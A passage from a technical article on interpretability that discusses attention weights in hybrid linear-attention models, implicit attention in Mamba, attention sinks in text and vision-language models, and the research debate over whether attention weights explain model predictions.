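However, length ignores direction. If the values of A and B pointed in opposite directions, their contributions of 0.30 would cancel out, and most of the head's output would come from C. Kobayashi and colleagues solve part of this problem by scoring a token across a whole layer, adding up its contributions from all the heads before measuring the length. This excludes contributions that cancel between heads but still counts those that cancel between tokens. Even a long contribution that nothing cancels may have no effect on the answer if later layers do not use it.

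*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes later methods that combine these corrections. They compute lengths of this kind in each layer, then apply rollout to those lengths instead of to the raw weights.

### Models in which most layers have no attention weights

The methods so far assume that every layer has a table of attention weights, but in several recent models most layers don't have one. Softmax attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that many developers now replace most of these layers with linear attention. A linear layer keeps a fixed-size table called its state. For each new token, the layer fades the state by some amount and adds the token's key and value to it. It then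 uses the token's query to read from the state, without ever computing a set of weights over the earlier tokens.

Su and colleagues give the layer counts for Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives those for Kimi K3:

| Model | Total layers | Linear layers | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 40 | 30 | 10 |
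| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 69 | 24 |

The change is recent. Kimi K3's predecessor used softmax attention in every layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). The change also affects maps of images, since Kimi K3 accepts images and Qwen's model cards list a vision encoder.

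A heat map "over all layers" of one of these models covers only the softmax layers, which are about a quarter of the total. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* place K3's softmax layers at every fourth layer, plus the last one. Between softmax layers there are usually three linear layers, each of which also moves information between positions. Rollout applied only to the softmax layers would ignore that movement.

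The softmax layers that remain are also harder to interpret. In Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, they have output gates that scale a head's output depending on the input, so a head can give a token a large weight while the gate lets almost none of the result through. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 instead groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and learns how much each layer should draw from the input, each completed block and the current block. Rollout assumes a fixed split between old and new information, which was already a rough assumption and does not describe this design at all.

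### Reconstructing weights for linear layers

It is still possible to work out after the fact how much each earlier token contributed to a linear layer's output. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this for Mamba, a design that also relies on a state of fixed size. (Some hybrid models, such as Nemotron-H, use its successor, Mamba-2, for most of the layers that mix tokens.) Mamba processes each entry of the hidden state, called a channel, separately. In a simplified version where the state h of a channel is a single number, each step is

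hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + bₜ·xₜ

yₜ = cₜ·hₜ

where x is the input, y is the output, a sets how much of the old state survives, b sets how much of the new token enters, and c sets how the layer reads the state. If the state starts at zero, substituting each step into the next gives, for the third token,

y₃ = c₃·a₃·a₂·b₁·x₁ + c₃·a₃·b₂·x₂ + c₃·b₃·x₃

The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in ordinary attention. The implicit weight of token j in output i is cᵢ·(aᵢ·…·aⱼ₊₁)·bⱼ, and the full table of these weights is the implicit attention matrix. For three tokens A, B and C, with every b and c equal to 1, a₂ = 0.9 and a₃ = 0.5, the weights in y₃ are 0.45, 0.5 and 1 respectively.

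As with ordinary attention, these weights depend on the input, because Mamba computes a, b and c from the tokens. Ali and colleagues could therefore use the matrices in rollout and draw heat maps of images. But there are important differences:

- The weights don't sum to 1. In the example they add up to 1.95, so they are not shares of anything.
- They can be negative, since b and c can be. Averaging over channels may then cancel out real contributions.
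- An older token's weight has to pass through every later a, so a single strong forgetting step reduces the weights of everything before it. A softmax head can give any weight to a token at any distance.
- There are far more matrices to combine. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads.

This first version also leaves out parts of the layer. Before the state update, Mamba blends each token with its immediate neighbours, and afterwards it applies a gate. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write the complete layer as a product of four matrices:

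H = W′ · α̂ · Z · M

M blends neighbours, Z is a scaling step that depends on the input, α̂ is the earlier implicit matrix and W′ is the gate. They report that H gave better explanations than α̂ alone for both images and text. They also derived similar matrices for other designs, including Griffin, RWKV and RetNet.

The implicit matrix H gives the layer's output for the input that produced it, but it can't be used to predict the output for a different input, because changing a token would also change the gate, the scaling and the forgetting. Softmax weights have the same limitation, as the example of removing A showed. An implicit matrix also covers only one layer, so it doesn't solve the problem of mixing across layers.

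The linear layers in Qwen3.5 and the Kimi models use a different update, which can overwrite what the state holds. Leaving out the forgetting, SemiAnalysis gives the update as

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ·(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)·kₜᵀ

Here S is the state, k and v are the new token's key and value, and β is the strength of the update. Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the state already returns for that key, so the update replaces some or all of it with the new value. Substituting each step into the next again produces a weight for every earlier token. Suppose that A and B have the same key and the same value, that the key has length 1, and that β is 1. Once the layer has processed A, the state already returns the right value, so B doesn't change it. The implicit weights nevertheless give B all the credit and A none, because the formula replaces A's value with B's even though the two are identical.

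## Attention sinks

In the earlier example of an attention head, the start marker received half the attention but added almost nothing to the head's output. Real models have many heads like this. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives a large share of attention whatever the input is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds that the token must also carry little information. The usual sinks are separators and full stops in BERT, the first few tokens and some punctuation in models that write text, and patches of plain background in models that process images. A raw attention map therefore often has bright spots that have nothing to do with the question.

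### Why the first token gets so much attention

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the pattern while trying to run language models on endless text. To save memory, they kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This worked until the first few tokens of the text dropped out, and then the model's predictions collapsed. The table gives the perplexity of Llama 2 13B on a long book. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 5 is about as bad as guessing among five equally likely tokens.)

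| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5158 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needed something in the first four positions, but line breaks did almost as well as the original tokens.

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to softmax, which forces a head to assign all its attention weight even when no token has useful information. The first tokens are convenient because every later position can attend to them. If their value vectors are also short, the weight on them adds little to the head's output.

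Suppose the example head has nothing to gather from sentences A, B and C. If the start marker's score rises from 2.3 to 6.9, its exponential rises from 10 to about 990. The weights become 0.99 for the marker and 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 for the sentences. The sentences now contribute a fiftieth of what they did before, so the head has almost no effect. If someone then deletes the marker, the weights on the sentences rise to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the head adds a lot of material that the model had learned to leave out.

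Leaving the marker off a heat map and rescaling the other weights is therefore misleading, because the map would show 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for both this head and the original one, although this head is almost inactive. Deleting a sink is also a poor test of whether its content is salient. Deleting the first four tokens made Llama's predictions much worse, but replacing them with other tokens had little effect, so the model depended on having tokens in those positions but hardly on which tokens they were.

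### A fixed bias or a gate

On one account, a sink works as a fixed bias, a learned constant that does not depend on the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. Over 98% of the vocabulary, when placed first in a text, develops enormous values in a few entries of the hidden state. Each layer rescales the hidden state before using it, which leaves little except those entries. Very different first tokens therefore become nearly identical and have nearly the same key in every text, and a head can learn queries that match that key. The enormous values are not essential, because the sinks remained when Sun and colleagues trained a model with a different kind of rescaling that mostly removed those values.

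Another account is that a sink works as a gate, which lets a head turn itself down when it has nothing to contribute. If so, a model with a real gate should not need sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each number in a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1:

gated output = y · σ(x·W)

Here y is the head's output, x is the hidden state at the current position, W is a learned table, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. Other kinds of gate did much less:

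| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate gate for each number in each head's output | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 7.3% |
| Gates shared between heads | 30.1% |
| Gates on the values instead of the output | 29.7% |
| Gates that ignore the input | 36.4% |
| Gates that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

As the gate account predicts, the sink mostly goes away only if each head can shut itself off at some positions and not others. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 7 billion parameters. Their measure, the sink ratio, is roughly the share of heads with a strong sink, so it is not comparable with the percentages above. It fell from 46.0% to 4.5% with gates that depend on the hidden state, but only to 41–44% with gates that ignore the input.

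Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect. Adding the gate lowered the first token's share from 31.6% to 26.1%, but three runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the difference could easily be noise. However, their models had about one million parameters and trained for just 1,500 steps. Their gates had an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so they had not learned to close. This is a good reason not to assume that a gated model has no sinks, but it is not much evidence against the effect in large models.

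In another, more informative experiment, Rizwan and colleagues trained the same small ungated model either to predict every token or to predict only the answer to a question at the end. The first token's share of attention was 31.6% when the model predicted every token and 4.9% when it predicted only the answer, with about the same accuracy on the question. This fits the idea that sinks form when a model has to produce an output at many positions where there is little useful information to gather. Sun and colleagues found that training only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text also cut the sink ratio, from 46.0% to 13.0%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough.

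The bias and gate accounts are compatible, and probably describe two parts of one mechanism. The sink's key hardly changes, but the query changes from position to position, so the head can put 50% of its attention on the sink at one position and 99% at the next.

Production models now use gates. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, note that Qwen3-Next adopted the gate from Qiu and colleagues. Attention maps of gated models should have fewer sinks, but they aren't necessarily easier to interpret, because the attention weights don't include the gate's effect. The gate also concentrated attention even more on individual tokens in the last layer of Qiu and colleagues' model.

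### Registers and the storage account

The third account, that sinks store information, comes from image models. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed bright specks in the attention maps of several vision transformers, which process images as patches. In the model they studied most closely, about 2% of patches had hidden states roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches mostly lay in uniform areas and looked like their neighbours. The long hidden states appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training.

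Darcet and colleagues trained probes on single patches to see what the hidden states encoded:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patches | Outlier patches |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The outlier patches had lost much of the information about their own location but held a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise patches it doesn't need and reuses them as storage. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, as alternative storage that doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and the outliers disappeared. On one benchmark, registers raised the score of a method that locates objects from the model's internal features from 35.3 to 55.4, although the score fell slightly for another model, from 38.8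 to 37.1. Registers have since become common, and *ViT-5* (2026), a recent vision transformer, includes four by default.

In these models, a bright patch of sky may hold information about the aeroplane next to it. The output could then depend on that patch even though the sky itself is irrelevant, and a map would show the information in the wrong part of the image.

As with other probes, these results don't show that the model uses the information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that a single constructed token could reproduce most of the effect of four trained registers, and suggests that their main role may be to hold the large values. Storage also doesn't explain very well why the first token of a text becomes a sink, because in models that write text, that token has no access to later tokens and can't collect information about them. In a vision transformer,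 all patches have access to each other, so no position has a built-in advantage. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) attributes the different locations of sinks in text and vision models to this difference in access.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that the language model in a vision-language model largely ignores the image encoder's sink tokens and develops its own sinks.

### Sinks in ten vision-language models

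Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied these sinks in ten open models. They mainly used V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in large pictures, with a box marking the object that each question is about. They count an image token as a sink if it meets two conditions:

- It receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the image's attention were spread evenly. For a picture of 3,300 tokens, this is about 3% of the attention on the image.
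- It lies outside the box.

By this definition, a bright token outside the box counts as a sink even if it shows something relevant. As a check, Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a generic prompt, and the set of sinks in the later layers stayed almost the same. Probably few of the sinks, then, depended on the question.

In seven of the models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. The choice of language model seems to affect this share most. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2% in the first and 24% in the second.

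**Finding sinks by the direction of their keys.** Each model also has a text sink, which is usually the first token. If image sinks work in the same way, their keys should point in the same direction as the text sink's key. Zhang and colleagues measure this with

alignment of token j = cos(kⱼ − k̄, k\* − k̄)

where kⱼ is the token's key, k̄ is the average key of the image tokens and k\* is the text sink's key. The cosine is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. They score a detector by how often it ranks a random sink above a random other image token, so 0.5 is chance. Alignment scored at least 0.99 in all seven models with strong sinks. The length of the hidden state, which earlier work had used, worked well in some models but scored only 0.25 in one.

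They then changed the keys to test whether alignment causes the attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys cut their share of the image's attention from 68% to 0%, while removing a random direction cut it only to 66%. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key raised their share from 0% to 97%.

**The key edit.** To clean up a map, Zhang and colleagues change the keys of image tokens whose alignment is above 0.5:

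new kⱼ = kⱼ − (kⱼ · u − m)·u

Here u is the text sink's key scaled to length 1, and m is the median of k · u over the image tokens. For example, if u is the first axis and m is 1, the key (9, 2, 3) becomes (1, 2, 3). This removes the token's unusual pull without changing its value or the rest of its key. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer qualify, the method doesn't change that layer.

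In the table, the first two columns of numbers come from the layer where sinks are strongest, and the third is an average over several layers. "Contribution" is the length of what the sinks add to a head's output, divided by the length of the whole output. It can exceed 1 because contributions can partly cancel each other out.

| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Sinks' contribution | Most-attended image token is on the object, before → after the edit | Same answer after the edit |
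|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0.11 | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0.13 | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% | 0.03 | 28% → 23% | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0.03 | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 8% | 0.03 | 60% → 59% | 93% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 0.01 | 59% (almost nothing to edit) | 97% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0.16 | 0% → 16% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1.20 | 1% → 0% | 85% |
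| Gemma-4-E4B | 66% | 1.00 | 0% → 0% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 81% | 1.07 | 0% → 0% | 78% |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit moved the brightest spot onto the right object in nearly half of the pictures, but almost none of the answers changed. The object became the brightest spot because the sinks no longer outranked it. The attention they had held went back to the text sink, and the object gained none.

The 0% figure understates how well the original map can do, because the sinks only appear about halfway through this model. In the best single layer, the original map's most-attended token was on the object in 80% of the pictures. But Zhang and colleagues needed the boxes to identify that layer, and Pixtral had no such layer.

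They also used the maps to choose a region to enlarge and show to the model again while it was reasoning. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the region chosen from the unedited map missed the object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the edited map. Where they tried both maps, showing the model the enlarged region raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the unedited map and 4.1 with the edited one. Like Liu and colleagues' highlighting experiment, this shows only that the edited maps are better at locating useful evidence.

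### How much the sinks contribute

The contribution column shows why the edit had so little effect in the four models with strong sinks outside the Gemma-4 family. Their sinks took 29–77% of the attention on the image, averaged head by head, but supplied only 3–16% of the length of the output. The sinks' values were less than a tenth as long as those of a typical image token. They also pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's value, so they mostly added more of what the head already had.

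The text sink itself contributed much more, between 38% and 66% of the output's length. A short value multiplied by a very large weight can still be the largest single contribution, especially when the head is otherwise nearly off. This complicates the idea that sinks are harmless because their values are close to zero. The sink's contribution is probably harmless mainly because it is almost the same for every input, as the bias account suggests, so the rest of the model can learn to allow for it.

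Zhang and colleagues also discarded half or three quarters of Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens partway through the model, ranking them by either the original or the edited map. No answers changed, even when the discarded tokens included the sinks. Discarding many ordinary tokens didn't change any answers either, so the result mostly shows that the answers no longer depended on much of the image by that point.

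The edit is less safe in small models. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it created a new sink in an early layer, and accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. The new sink received nearly 1,000 times the attention it would have if attention were spread evenly. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers avoided most of the damage.

### The exception: Gemma-4

Most of Gemma-4's layers use a sliding window, in which each position has access only to a limited number of tokens before it. A large picture between the start of the prompt and the question puts the text sink out of reach, and a few image tokens take its place. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the picture until the whole prompt fitted in the window, the image's share of the question's attention in these layers fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and 37–49% went to the text before the picture. (Shrinking the picture also made it blurrier, so this isn't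 a perfectly clean test.)

Gemma-4's image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and their contribution is at least as long as the head's entire output vector. Removing this contribution substantially changes the output's direction. The same pattern on an attention map can therefore reflect a large contribution in Gemma-4 and almost none in Qwen3-VL.

It is less clear that the content of those patches affects Gemma-4. The tokens could be supplying something close to a constant, as the text sink does elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this by changing the patches in the picture. The edit's effect on the answers was also inconsistent. It considerably changed the probabilities of Gemma-4-12B's first answer token on V\* but barely changed them on a similar benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues have not found out why.

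### What to check before calling a bright spot salient

An easy first check for sinks is to ask a different question about the same input. A spot that stays highlighted is probably a sink, though it could also be an object that matters to both questions. *SAGE* (2026) found that the early and final layers of a vision-language model highlighted nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while the regions highlighted by the middle layers changed with it. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the most-attended tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B depended most on the question in layers 18 to 21 of 36.

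Brightness alone isn't enough to identify a sink. Zhang and colleagues blanked every image token that received more than 100 times the even share of attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this improved the maps less than half as much as the key edit did. In the three models with weak sinks, 25–86% of the blanked tokens were on the object in question, so the maps got worse. It is better to look at the direction of the key, or to multiply the attention weights by the values, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for text.

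Removing the sinks doesn't make the rest of the map reliable. In the later layers of Zhang and colleagues' edited maps, the brightest token was still on the edge of the picture several times more often than expected by chance. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) found that the keys of ordinary image and question tokens also point partly along the sink's direction, to different degrees. This affects how much attention the tokens receive relative to each other, so some of the brightness of a moderately bright patch may come from the same mechanism.

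None of these checks measures influence on the answer, so the last step is still to change the input. The experiment with line breaks suggests replacing the content of the patch or word while keeping the token in place, because deleting a sink can disrupt a model that doesn't use its content. Replacing other parts of the same size provides a control. If the answer depends on the bright spot's content and not on that of the controls, there is good reason to call the spot salient.

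## Whether attention weights track influence

Even an attention map without sinks could misrepresent which words or patches influenced the answer. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how far to trust attention weights. The early experiments used much simpler models than today's, which makes it easier to see what can go wrong.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a hidden state from each word to the next. Their networks read in both directions, so the hidden state at each word also contains information from the words around it. A single attention head gives each word one weight, and a classifier makes its prediction from the weighted sum of the hidden states. Each text therefore has only one attention map, with no layers or heads to combine.

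Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and compared that ranking with rankings by gradient (the output's sensitivity to each word) and by leave-one-out. The table gives the average agreement as Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ranges cover the classes the network could predict.

| Task | Agreement with gradients | Agreement with leave-one-out |
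|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 0.34–0.36 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Online posts: hockey or baseball | 0.11–0.18 | 0.08–0.16 |
| News: business or world | 0.40–0.41 | 0.33–0.39 |
| Hospital records: diabetes or not | 0.31–0.36 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Hospital records: acute or chronic anaemia | 0.48–0.50 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.33–0.39 | 0.41–0.44 |

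A τ of 0.3 means that two rankings agree on 65% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. This is weak agreement, but some of the weakness may come from how it is measured. Kendall's τ counts every pair equally, including pairs of unimportant words whose order hardly matters. Leave-one-out also misses redundant evidence, so a head that gave nearly all its weight to A and B in the three-sentence example would not score higher for doing so.

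Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would change the prediction. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). In many texts, shuffling made little difference even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words, and the search often found weights that hardly overlapped with the originals. For example, one network classified a film review as negative with high confidence, and its attention map highlighted the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" gave essentially the same output.

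The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, where shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, such as "diabetic", determine the prediction in these records.

They argue that a map can't explain a prediction if a very different map would have gone with the same prediction. But this can happen for two quite different reasons. Suppose that a head adds up the evidence for "Turin" in the hidden states of A, B and C:

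| Weights on A, B and C | Total if the states hold 2, 2 and 0 | Total if the states hold 2, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the middle column, the weights can move between A and B because the two sentences are redundant. A map that highlights A still fairly describes where most of the evidence came from. In the last column, the network has already copied the answer into the hidden state at C, so the weights make no difference, and a map could highlight an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the canteen. Finding alternative weights doesn't show whether redundancy or mixing is responsible.

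### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, got closer to separating the two by varying how much their networks mixed words before the attention layer. They also tested a weaker claim, that the weights show the importance of the hidden states they apply to, whatever those states contain. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran only the final classifier. The tasks were sorting questions into ten topics and predicting review ratings.

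Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights. But even an item with a much larger weight often had only a slightly larger effect. Some of the recurrent networks attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. In 84–90% of texts, neither removing the highest-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed these networks' decision. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since any one of several sentences in a question about sport may be enough to identify the topic.

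Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. Removing them in order of attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order, but more than ordering them by the gradient with respect to each weight. In all 16 networks that mixed information across words before applying attention, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

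The results depended heavily on how much the network mixed information across words. When a recurrent network had mixed the whole text, the decision often stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner when each hidden state drew only on a few neighbouring words, and sooner still with no mixing. Without mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. Attention weights were therefore most informative when each hidden state represented a single word. This suggests that raw weights are less informative in the later layers of transformers, where every earlier layer has mixed the words.

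### The case for attention

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing and noted that gradients and leave-one-out agree well with each other. But they rejected the argument from alternative attention weights for two reasons.

Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the network that computes them and picked new weights separately for each text. The longer film reviews average 179 words, so the search could adjust about 179 numbers to reproduce a single output, and it would be surprising if the search failed. Finding such weights doesn't show that any trained network would produce them.

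Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation can be valid without being the only valid one. This is a good reply when the evidence is redundant, as in the middle column of the example, but not when mixing has made the weights irrelevant.

They proposed four tests of their own and ran them on the same kind of recurrent network:

1. **Equal weights.** They trained networks that had to give every word the same weight. The F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for business and world news. If a network hardly needs attention, changing its weights is bound to have little effect, so they left this task and the hockey and baseball task out of the other tests.
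2. **Different starting points.** They trained eight networks from different random starting values to see how much attention varies anyway. It was surprisingly stable for short film reviews. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.
3. **A simpler classifier.** They imposed the attention weights on a classifier that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights helped it.
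4. **A trained adversary.** They trained a second network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to work with one set of parameters for all texts.

The adversary succeeded on all four remaining tasks, matching the original's F1 scores although its attention differed by more than 0.4 on average, on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap. But for the same change in output, its attention could not move as far from the original's as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. Short film reviews were again an exception, because attention there could change almost without limit without affecting the output.

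The table gives the simpler classifier's F1 scores. The adversaries here are more extreme, and their attention differed from the original by about 0.6.

| Weights imposed on the classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights the classifier learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
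| The adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention helped on every task, and the adversary's attention was much worse on three of the four. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention isn't arbitrary, which seems right. But the test measures whether the weights favour words that are useful for the task, and a useful word may have had no influence on the original network's prediction. The weights also come from a network that had read the whole text, so they could carry information that the simpler classifier can't get from single words.

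### What the two sides agreed on

In December 2023, one author from each paper gave a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). They agreed that both searches had found alternative weights, and that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation, depending on the dataset and model. They also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes. Jain's side had asked in reply whether attention shows which of these causes the model used, and none of the 2019 experiments settles that.

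The adversary results support opposite readings. On some tasks, predictions changed quickly as the adversary's attention moved away from the original, which suggests that the weights are hard to manipulate. But the changes were small in absolute terms, and networks with different starting points varied a lot too, so the same results could also count against attention.

Jain and Wiegreffe were more pessimistic about transformers. They calculated that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, which has 40 layers with 40 heads each, computes about 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 tokens. They consider attention "no longer very useful for instance-level explanations", meaning explanations of single outputs, but think it still matters for understanding how transformers work in general.

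### Attention and behaviour in current language models

Later studies of language models have mostly found that the average amount of attention on a piece of text is a poor indicator of its effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a word that the model was otherwise very likely to use. The mention of the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it obeyed, while the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases.

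*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. Only one kind changed the model's behaviour, and it received less attention than another kind that had no effect. More surprising wording seemed to receive more attention. This comparison used only 36 matched cases and one layer. Both studies averaged over heads, so they could have missed an informative head.

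Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the attention directly. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help models carry information across a sentence, so they increased the attention on these tokens. Before softmax, they added a fixed amount δ to the score of each one:

new sⱼ = sⱼ + δ

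With δ = 2, average attention on these tokens rose by 16–24%, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in one model. This rise is surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so in a single head the rise would be this small only if these tokens already received about 80% of the attention.

Dangal and Shakya found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter Llama got worse by up to 5 points on their measure of how performance declines with distance, but they ran this test only twice. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. They checked the shift in attention only for tokens five positions back, so the bias may not have shifted attention at the distances of 40 to 90 tokens they also tested.

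They conclude that average attention describes the computation but doesn't drive it. The experiment shows only that giving these tokens more attention than the model learned to give them didn't help. It doesn't show whether the original weights reflected influence, because a model could depend heavily on a comma and gain nothing from attending to it more.

Dangal and Shakya's other main argument is about how quickly attention falls with distance. In a test of recalling one made-up name among four, OPT-1.3B put the right name first in 84.0% of trials at a distance of 80 tokens, and the smaller Llama did so in 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what they would expect from attention. But OPT's attention also fell less with distance (by 82%, compared with 90% for Llama), so the model that kept more attention on distant tokens recalled them better. A better argument for their view is that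 recall in both models improved with distance while attention fell. However, the facts were also further apart at longer distances, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

With vision-language models, people often take a sharp attention map as a sign that the answer is reliable. Mann and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, using 3,090 questions about whether objects are present, how many there are, where they are and similar matters. They measured sharpness in two ways:

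- The number of separate bright areas, not counting the largest, had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was correct (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036).
- The entropy of the map, which is higher when attention is more spread out, had a correlation of −0.012 (−0.047 to 0.024).

The cases they examined suggest why. In about 15% of a sample of LLaVA's errors, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. The model might attend only to a chair and still answer "No" when asked whether there was a chair. In about 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, and scattered attention is appropriate for such questions.

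This is good evidence against using sharpness as a measure of trustworthiness, at least in these fairly small models, but not evidence that attention fails to track influence. Sharpness doesn't measure whether the attention is in the right place, and a model can depend on a region and still misinterpret it.

The evidence on influence comes from the masking experiment described earlier, in which masking the most-attended patches lowered LLaVA's score by 8.2 points and PaliGemma's by 11.3. Mann and colleagues give no result for Qwen2-VL. They also don't report a control that masked a random 30% of patches, although they did use random controls when deleting neurons. Masking that much of a picture would probably lower scores whichever patches were chosen. The drops therefore show that the models relied on something in the masked patches, but not that the most-attended patches mattered most.

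*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations and masking results. The earlier paper's seven authors all wrote this one too, and it appears to describe the same experiments, so it doesn't count as a replication.

The simple sharpness measures scored 0.50, which is chance, at separating LLaVA's right answers from its wrong ones. The attention maps did contain some information about correctness, since a small neural network trained on the maps from all 32 layers scored 0.725. They were still a poor source of it compared with the hidden states, where a probe on the best layer scored 0.956.

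### Learning which heads to trust

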